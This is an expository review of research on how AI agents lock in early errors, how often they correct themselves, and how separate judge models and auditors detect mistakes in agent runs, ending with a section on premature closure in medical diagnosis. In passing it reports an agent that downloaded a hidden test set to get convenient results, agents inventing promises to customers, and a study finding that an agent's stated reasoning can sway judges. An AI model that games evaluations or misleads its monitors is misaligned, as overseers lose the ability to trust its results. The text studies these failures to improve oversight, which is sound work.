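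The middle row is hard to compare with the others because those documents appeared only if a later search matched them, and some agents may never have seen them. The first and last rows are easier to compare with each other, since the researchers placed those documents directly in the search results. But a document from the last search is also among the newest material when the agent starts to write, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recency from the effect of doing no further research.

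The models could recognise the false documents. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all judged misleading. Yet those three accepted the claims when they appeared during a research task. In DeerFlow, an instruction to treat search results as unverified until reliable evidence supported them lowered adoption of the false claims from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

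This result is consistent with the finding that failed runs usually go wrong early. The median of 0.18 describes only errors that led to failure, and agents may make many other early errors that they correct. The median therefore can't show that an early error is more dangerous than a late one. Zhu and colleagues tested that by introducing the same false claim at different times.

The type of task matters too. A research agent's later searches bring in independent sources, and its report need not depend on the first document it found. Even so, four in ten reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents appeared in the first search. In the git run, all the later work depended on step 2. An early error is most dangerous when later steps build on it without testing it. Late errors are also dangerous, because few steps remain to test them.

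## How far agents can correct their own errors

Agents sometimes fix their own false beliefs. Estimates of the share of errors they fix range from less than a fifth to more than half, partly because researchers define errors and recovery differently.

### Recovery after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues examined 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, led away from a solution, and was a decision rather than just a look at some files. An agent counted as having recovered if it solved the task despite the mistake.

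The agent failed to recover from its first mistake in 69.5% of the approximately 1,120 runs that had one, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake, according to a model that read its reasoning. When nothing had visibly broken, the agent caught its mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover, doesn't notice the mistake and carries on. Each part is common, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of these runs.

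The 69.5% figure doesn't measure how often agents fail to correct errors in general. A slip that the agent fixed at the next step may not have counted as a mistake, because the definition requires harm to the task. An agent that undid its mistake but lacked the skill to finish the task would still count as not having recovered.

*When to Intervene?* scores each error separately, based only on whether the agent removed that obstacle. By this measure, agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they had recovered from some, which is close to the 20.6% they completed when they had recovered from none.

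Other measured rates are lower. In *GTAGym* (2026), agents playing a video game recovered from 31.7% of first errors within ten decisions. In the tool-use tasks of *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B went on to correct 18.7% of its wrong steps.

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the annotators accepted every step, so there was no identifiable first mistake. In the restart experiments on coding runs, the chance of success declined gradually in many of the failures. Lock-in is a poor description of both kinds of run, because they have no decisive error to recover from.

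These runs also inflate another of the study's main results. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs (a figure caption gives 83.5%), with no sign at the end that the agent had failed. But a run with no marked mistake automatically counts as ending on a correct step. If the percentage covers all failed runs, as its definition implies, about half of it comes from runs with no marked mistake. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, the share would still be about seven in ten.

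### Why streaks of wrong steps are short

The step labels also show that errors cluster. In software tasks, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time, while the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

One can treat these percentages as a *two-state chain*, in which every step is either correct or wrong and the odds for the next step depend only on the current one. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. A streak of wrong steps reaches a second step with probability b, a third with probability b², and so on. Its average length is therefore

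1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

For software tasks this is 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps, and for terminal tasks about 2.4. The chain also gives the share of steps that are wrong in a long run:

a / (a + 1 − b)

This comes to 4.8% for software and 11.2% for terminal tasks, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% in the labelled data.

Agents usually return to correct steps soon after a wrong one, but they don't necessarily return to the right task. In runs with a marked mistake, the agent took an average of about 10 steps from that mistake onwards in software tasks and 22 in terminal tasks. Runs with errors contained an average of 2.8 wrong steps in software tasks and 7.5 in terminal tasks. These averages come from overlapping but not identical sets of runs, but they suggest that around two thirds of the steps from the first mistake onwards were reasonable, given what the agent knew. Lock-in mostly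 consists of steps that are sensible individually but rest on a false premise, as when the git agent carefully wrote pages into the wrong folder.

The average streak length depends little on the chain's assumptions, but predictions about long streaks depend on them much more. The average is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of streaks, apart from streaks that the end of a run cuts short. The chain implies that only 2.7% of streaks in software tasks reach five steps (0.404⁴), assuming that every run has the same odds and that an agent is as likely to escape after four wrong steps as after one. Long streaks are probably more common than this and concentrated in hard tasks. Hard tasks could also explain part of the gap between 3.0% and 40.4%.

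The labels matter even more. If an annotator had judged each step by whether it served the real task, rather than whether it made sense to the agent, they would have marked all of the git agent's page-writing as wrong, and the streak of wrong steps would have lasted as long as the lock-in.

### Feedback from the task

Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake. Terminal agents noticed more of their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In a software project, tests can expose an error the agent missed and confirm its repair, whereas many terminal tasks have no such check.

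Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake had recovery rates within two percentage points of those that didn't. Comparing software tasks with terminal tasks doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment is better evidence of that effect, because a "verification failed" message improved completion on the same tasks.

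More recent agents also struggle when nobody tells them about an error. Hu, Li and colleagues (*CUA-Recovery*, 2026) restarted six agents partway through their own failed runs of desktop workflows, between 0 and 25 steps after the original error. GPT-5.5 did best, but even from its best starting point it completed only 25.5% of cases in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%. From a clean start, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the simpler tasks used to build the workflows. The two GPT-5.5 results aren't directly comparable, because the workflows were longer and the recovery test included only those the agent had already failed.

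The agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, so the one showing the original error dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps later. GPT-5.5 then recognised a problem more often (21.0% of cases, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage was easier to see by then, but that its cause had become harder to trace.

An agent that doesn't recover from an error may be only a move or two away from recovering. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a text game about household chores, where a program can calculate the shortest solution from any position. It replayed 72 failed runs by Qwen3-8B in which a move had made the task longer or impossible. Without help, the agent succeeded in 8% of the replays. Correcting the first bad move raised this to 59%, and leaving that move in place but dictating the next two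 raised it to 58%. Most of these mistakes were therefore reversible, unlike deleting the only copy of a file, but the agent usually failed to recover without help.

### The self-correction blind spot

An agent may also fail to correct an error that it has the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for this by placing identical errors in two positions. In one version, the model's reply already began with the error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and the model continued from there. In the other, the error was in the user's message and the model wrote a new reply. The 2,047 problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

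The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. With that word, the older DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 90.2% of the time, up from 56.7% and almost as often as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

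Tsui blames the training data, because models learn to converse from polished answers that rarely include a mistake and its correction. In the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with medians of 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

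A second explanation is that the model represents text differently depending on who is speaking. For each of two models, Tsui measured the average difference in activations between the two versions of the test, then steered the activations for the model's own errors towards the pattern for a user's errors. Both models corrected themselves more often. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way. Tsui suggests that the word tends to come before a reconsideration in ordinary text.

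But the test can't separate who made the error from where it appears. When the error is in the model's own reply, the model can end the reply there, but after a user's message it has to start a new one. Nam and colleagues had their models start a new reply in both cases, and errors attributed to the user did slightly more harm than the model's own. Starting a new reply may therefore matter more than who made the error.

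The average of 64.5% is also a poor measure of how often models miss errors in normal use, because Tsui planted the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's work. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Every problem in the main test contained an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

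### Asking a model to reconsider

A model performs *intrinsic self-correction* when it revises its answer without new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of that time struggled to do this on reasoning problems. The models sometimes became less accurate because they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

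The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no study in which a model successfully corrected its own errors on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to generate. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks unusually well suited to it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, still treats self-correction as an open question.

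Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates the answers a model fixes from those it spoils. Let A be the share of answers that are correct at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows,

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. This requires A < R / (R + H), where A is the share of answers that are correct before revision, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Suppose a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its correct ones. If it starts with 60 correct answers out of 100, it fixes 16 and spoils 3. If it starts with 90, it fixes 4 and spoils 4.5, so revision slightly lowers its accuracy.

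Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on yes/no reading questions, school mathematics and questions about causes. Four of the results show how much the starting point matters (the break-even column gives R / (R + H)):

| Model and task | Correct at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | +25.5 | 65% |
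| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | −1.1 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | +6.5 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, mathematics | 92.5% | 27 | 31 | −0.3 | 91% |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one changed only 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 19% for the smaller one, but it still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to fix. The smaller model's gain may overstate its ability to correct itself. Its initial accuracy of 17.4% on school mathematics suggests that it first answered with little or no working, so the revision may have been its first proper attempt. The Phi-4 result is also flawed, because a length limit cut off many of the model's lines of reasoning.

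Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. On the reading questions, Zhang tested 11 models with five wordings of the request to revise, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least. When the wording pushed harder for a change, the additional changes spoiled more answers than they fixed.

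Stronger models may be worse at fixing the errors that remain, but this is less clear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors and a DeepSeek model only 16.7%, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. But the DeepSeek model answered 94% of 500 questions correctly, so it fixed about 5 of its 30 errors, and a few more fixes would have removed the difference.

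The equation gives a fix and a spoiled answer equal weight. An agent might have good reason to give the spoiled answer more, for example if a wrong revision sends an email or deletes a file. With 130 fixes and 44 spoiled answers, revision stops being worthwhile once a spoiled answer does about three times as much harm as a fix does good.

As agents improve, a larger share of their self-criticism can be unjustified. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested SE-Agent, an existing method in which an agent criticises and rewrites its own work, on travel planning. As the underlying model got stronger, the share of SE-Agent's criticisms that were justified fell from 99% to 49%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it made 95 unnecessary corrections, and 40 of them lowered the score.

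### Training agents to recover

Reasoning models are better at correcting themselves, probably because reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer even if the model made and repaired mistakes along the way. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message.

An agent can learn to avoid a mistake without learning what to do after making one. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B received a standard form of training in which a better-informed copy of the model scores its actions. The share of household tasks it failed fell from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a bad move fell only from 51% to 49%. The training had made the original bad moves very unlikely, but the model still gave the best alternative a probability of less than 1%. It would rarely try that move,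 so it had little chance to earn a reward for it.

He and colleagues therefore trained the model directly to recover from mistakes. A larger model identified the likely mistake in a run and suggested a good action for that step and each of the next few. The smaller model then learned to choose such actions without these suggestions. It recovered more than three times as often as it did with the standard training. For a Nemotron model working on real software bugs, the method raised the success rate by 3.2%, compared with 0.2% for the standard training.

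Hu and colleagues obtained similar results by training a Qwen3.5 model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery in desktop tasks. The model then recognised 35.2% of the errors in its earlier work, up from 19.9%. An equal amount of training on error-free runs raised this only to 23.6%, so the model had learned something from the recoveries that error-free runs didn't teach. Its success rate from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%. But it still couldn't complete any task that it resumed 20 or more steps after its own error.

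Outside feedback continues to help much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

### Re-asking, restarting, revising and checking

Re-asking is the simplest way to make an agent reconsider, but it adds no evidence. Giving the agent more room to think may not help either. When Zhang, Popa and colleagues tripled how much Claude models could think, performance didn't consistently improve. The models did nearly all of their thinking on the first turn and almost none when they put together the final plan, which was where errors got in. In 27 of 112 failed travel plans, the agent had found the right value earlier but wrote a wrong one in the final plan.

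More specific instructions seem to work better. *PIVOT* is a set of prompts that tell the agent to plan first, compare its results with the plan at intervals, try a different approach after a failure, and check every requirement before it finishes. Removing the final check lowered travel-planning scores by an average of 13.3 points, more than removing any other part. But incomplete versions of the method sometimes scored lower than an agent with none of these prompts, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the check by itself.

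*Restarting* removes the false belief from the context, along with any correct work. It is most useful when the mistake happened by chance, as with the coding agent that sometimes solved its task if it restarted before a misleading file search. But the agent may make the same assumption again, and restarting it doesn't restore files it has changed. In the travel tasks, an agent that knew what had gone wrong scored 5.6 points higher when it repaired its existing run than when it planned again from the original request.

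*Revising the stated premise* means writing down the assumption behind the work and asking what supports it. None of these studies tests this on its own, but *PIVOT* comes close. Its agent looks for the earliest step that its own evidence contradicts, keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. Even when the agent judged its own work, the full method beat an ordinary agent in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's travel-planning score rose from 86.0 to 89.3.

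But finding the right step is difficult. In a related test, Zhang, Popa and colleagues tried to find where a run became stuck by having Claude Opus 4.5 continue it from different steps. With a single attempt from each step, the point they found was within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time. Knowing where an error is isn't always enough, either. All three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* were worse at fixing errors when given a hint about where the error was.

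*Checking the environment* is the only one of the four that brings in new evidence. A second version of *PIVOT* showed the agent which requirements its work had failed to meet, but not how to meet them. On shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98.3% of the time with this information and 55.8% when it judged its own work. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 76.7% and 20.0%. The scores with this information are upper limits, because it came from the same program that scored the final result, whereas an ordinary agent would have to devise its own checks. The gain was much smaller on open-ended research questions (from 64.8% to 71.5% for Opus 4.6), where the agent had often never found the facts it needed.

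The four methods would have given the git agent very different chances of catching its error at step 12. If someone had asked whether it was sure, it could have reread a blank line and a series of well-made pages. If it had restarted, it might have run the same command and seen the same blank line. Writing down "I am inside the repository" would at least have shown that only the blank line supported the claim. Printing the current folder's name would have shown in one step whether the claim was true, but the agent would first have needed a reason to doubt where it was.

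## How well a separate model can find the error

A separate model reading the git run might notice that the whole plan was based only on a blank line. It didn't write the plan, so it has no earlier decisions to stay consistent with. The error also wouldn't be in its own reply, where the self-correction blind spot appears. Its context can be much shorter too. Song (2026) estimates in *Cross-Context Review* that reviewing a finished document takes about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced it often holds more than 50,000.

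A second copy of the same model has the same training and probably the same gaps. Song used Claude to draft a paper and had fresh sessions review it. One session found 15 errors but missed false author names in 7 of the 15 references. A later session that focused on the references found the false names. Song suggests that models tend not to question citations because they can't check them without outside tools.

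A separate model may also depend on the agent's own account of events. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's stated reasoning can sway judges even when its actions are unchanged.

### Reviewing in a new session

To test the value of a fresh start, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 short pieces in Korean: 10 programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece. One program, for example, counted Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

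Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported errors that were planted ones) with recall R (the share of planted errors found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Where the review took place | First time | Second time | Third time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished piece | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
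| New session, with the piece and the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review after a first | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable (p = 0.004). A new session did not clearly beat a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed that it did, based on the first set of reviews alone, but Song withdrew the claim. Song also excluded one set because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited output. With that set included, all three comparisons would have favoured the new session.

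A difference in language complicates even the result that held up. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second review, but even the best condition found an average of only 1.4 of the five planted errors. It also reported 3.1 other problems, some of which may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. More discussion doesn't seem to help. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) used the same 30 pieces and let the reviewer question the author before reviewing again, but this did not improve on a single pass.

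Many of Song's errors were visible in the finished piece, which may be why knowing the original request didn't help. But nothing in the finished pages could reveal the git agent's error, so a reviewer has to read the run to find errors like that.

### Locating the first mistake in a long run

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests whether a separate model can find the error in an agent's run. Rahman and colleagues turned their annotated runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which has 1,423 runs and more than 44,000 labelled steps. They asked six models, all now superseded, to read each run, decide whether it contained a mistake and name the step where it first went wrong.

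| Judge model | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

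(The last column is approximate. It follows from each model's published precision and recall and the benchmark's 306 failed and 294 correct software runs.)

The best judge identified the step with the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of the runs of each kind. That may be close enough to show a person where to start reading, but an agent that restarts three steps too late will keep the false premise.

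Some of the low scores come from judges marking failed runs as correct. Opus 4.6 did this for two thirds of the failed software runs, so it could not have named a step in them. The human labels are uncertain too. Two annotators agreed well, but not perfectly, about the step (a kappa of 0.73), and agreement drops on longer runs. In the collection that Qi and colleagues annotated, agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

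On biological data analysis, where runs averaged only 10 steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time. A short run gives a judge less to read and fewer steps to choose from. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also used mostly short runs, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and outcome. The best of its 20 judges agreed with human labels on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. That figure also counts error-free runs that the judge correctly left unflagged.

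Rahman and colleagues report that deciding whether a run failed is much easier than finding where it went wrong. In the software runs, though, this difference is mostly an effect of the scoring. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, 69.9%, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored 67.5%, because about half of the runs had failed. The last two columns of the table show that judges that flagged more of the failed runs generally also flagged more of the correct ones, and the gap between the two rates was never more than 28 percentage points.

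Wang and colleagues estimate that a separate model could have caught the error in 74% of their runs, but this figure counts runs where the evidence was available. A judge would still have to recognise that evidence among dozens of ordinary steps, without flagging runs that went well.

### Training a small model for the job

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels and had it write a step-by-step analysis of each run in the training set, then trained Scout to imitate 1,904 of these analyses. After that, they used reinforcement learning to reward Scout for reaching the human verdicts on its own.

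The reward needed some care, because most steps in a run are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and R_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a model that accepted everything would earn 0.5 without catching a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues used the product instead, so the reward for a failed run was

0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · (1 if Scout says that the run failed, otherwise 0)

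Accepting every step now earns nothing. Accepting 90% of the correct steps and catching half of the wrong ones earns 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.3, or about 0.62. On a run without mistakes, Scout earned the 0.7 only if it accepted every step.

On runs it hadn't seen, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. The researchers then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0% and 75.6%.

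On the terminal tasks, the improvement amounts to seven or eight more solved out of 89. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain why it did so well on them. The gain on software tasks is smaller than it looks, because a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash already succeeded 76.8% of the time.

Choosing an attempt is also different from finding an error. Scout ranked attempts by how likely each was to be correct, which doesn't require locating the errors in them. Ranking can't help when every attempt rests on the same false premise. A verifier like Scout also needs thousands of labelled runs, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly to produce and often ambiguous.

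### How a judge can seem to detect what it can't see

A judge may catch many faulty runs only because it flags many runs of every kind. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests for this with a simulated customer-support desk where the right answer is always known. A fixed script handles each request correctly. A second program then makes one change to the script's actions, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, and replays the rest. Each faulty run can then be compared with a clean original that differs only by that change and its effects. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

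Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, even though nothing it could read had changed.

The explanation lies in the clean runs. The judge disliked some ordinary replies, and flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. Suppose someone removes the eligibility check from all 17. The replies stay the same, so the judge flags the same 13, and its recall is 76%. *Paired discrimination* exposes this by subtracting one rate from the other:

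Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Paired discrimination, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, is 13/17 − 13/17 = 0 here. A judge that detects every fault and raises no false alarms scores 1. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software for running the model, the judge's recall on these faults fell by up to 54 points, to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was still zero, so the judge's ability to detect faults had not changed.

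A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was an extreme case. It received every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it saw all the steps and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1. The instructions mattered too, since its score fell to 0.69 when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

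However, the step-checking judge did not reliably check the final reply. It scored only 0.18 on faults that added an invented promise to that message. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run. It caught one invented sentence, an apology offering a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. Taking a majority vote over three judgments tripled the cost and did not measurably improve the results, because all three missed mostly the same faults.

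These planted faults are much tidier than real ones. Mohammadi also had the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker failed 13 of the runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. These early stops did change the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6. However, the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checker, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The sample is small, and the checker couldn't detect every kind of fault. But the step-checking judge had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi planted, so a high score on planted faults doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch an agent's own.

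### Auditing a report with and without the record

A research report makes many claims that a reader can't check from the text. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much the underlying record helps in checking them. Their system carries out long research projects and saves every query, result and version of the code. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for instance by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

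The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. Calling every claim misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have left most of the altered claims unflagged when it had only the report. That is reasonable for a reader with no evidence, and "uncertain" earned no credit. But it also means that a careful model reading only a well-written report will usually have no grounds to object.

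The auditors did worse in the same test on two other systems, whose records were less orderly. One altered report gave the share of stars observed in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true number was in a separate file that the data summary pointed to. In another report, the alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered over separate experiments.

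The test is also easier than reviewing a failed run. Every altered claim contradicted the record, so the auditor only had to compare two accounts. The git agent's false premise would have appeared in both its record and its report. Queen and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of finding errors in a record, not of scientific correctness.

Some of the faults the researchers found in real use were closer to that case. In a genetics project, the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as related. The conclusion matched the record, but both were wrong. An audit revealed the method, but someone had to know enough biology to see that it made no sense. Another audit traced suspiciously convenient data to a download of the hidden test set. The researchers restored the project to the end of the previous round and continued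 with stricter controls.

The final experiment tested the same help on people. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a system-generated paper to which the study's organisers had added 36 mistakes. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the full record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, while those without it averaged 0.25, or one error in total.

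The difference is large, but the study can't show what caused it. The organisers barred the first group from using any AI tools, so the second group had both a better record and an assistant to read it. Reviewers with the code and an ordinary chatbot might have closed part of the gap. With four people in each group, a single skilled reviewer could also shift the average a lot, and the researchers call the study preliminary. Even the second group found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in its hour.

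### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs the original request, including its requirements, because an agent can carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong task. Zhao and colleagues' monitor, for example, caught more locked-in runs once it had the requirements. The reviewer also needs the agent's actions and the unedited output of each one. It should get the final report too, as a list of claims to check against that output.

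It is less clear whether a reviewer should see the agent's thoughts. They can mislead a judge, but the false premise is often plainer in them than in any command. None of these studies compared reviewers who saw the thoughts with reviewers who didn't. Until a study does, the safest approach is probably to show the thoughts to the reviewer as claims that need support from the output.

In the git run, a reviewer who had the commands and their output could have seen that the only support for the claim that the agent was inside the repository was a blank line. That would have shown that the claim was unsupported, but not that it was false. To find out before step 23 that it was false, the reviewer would have needed access to the machine, or at least a way to have one more command run on it.

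## Premature closure in medical diagnosis

A physician who doubts a diagnosis can usually question the patient again or order another test, much as a reviewer with access to the machine could have checked which folder the git agent was in. But something has to prompt that doubt, and physicians tend to form a diagnosis early, which then influences the questions they ask.

### From the first cue to a diagnosis

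When a physician meets a patient, similarities to earlier patients quickly bring one or a few possible diagnoses to mind (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*). The physician uses these hypotheses to decide what to look for. For example, chest pain may suggest a heart attack, so the physician asks whether the pain spreads to the arm and orders an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The results strengthen or weaken the hypothesis, and at some point the physician settles on a diagnosis.

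Physicians need this shortcut because they can't ask every question or order every test. The early guess is also often right. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the main complaint alone. But a physician who settles on a diagnosis too soon may never ask the question that would have pointed to a different one, leaving the patient's record without evidence against the first.

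Stopping early often does no harm. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two observers rated 70 simulated emergencies handled by 25 doctors in their first year after medical school. They saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions and anchoring in 75.7%, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 85%. At least 42 sessions must have had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. However, doctors who anchored tended to take longer to reach the diagnosis.

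### A misleading finding, early or late

A misleading finding could end a physician's search for a diagnosis early, or it could prolong the search by setting up a conflict between two diagnoses. Reasoning models showed the second pattern in experiments by Dang and colleagues, reasoning for longer when their first guess was far from their final answer. Al Essa and colleagues tested which pattern occurs in medical students.

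In one study, 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates worked through 12 written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases with a misleading finding at the beginning, four with one at the end and four without one. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each.

One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen and a history of heavy drinking. The examination found a liver with an irregular surface, spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest and swollen ankles, which together suggest cirrhosis. The misleading finding was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. If a student diagnosed a recurrence of the cancer, the researchers counted that as an error caused by this finding.

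Two experts gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong.

| Misleading finding | Average score (95% confidence interval) | Share naming the misleading diagnosis | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 (0.22–0.32) | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 (0.12–0.21) | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 (0.06–0.16) | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |

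The misleading finding lowered accuracy whether it came early or late, and it more than doubled the share of answers that named the misleading diagnosis. Accuracy was lowest when the finding came first, but the difference between early and late was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that an early misleading finding does more harm than a late one.

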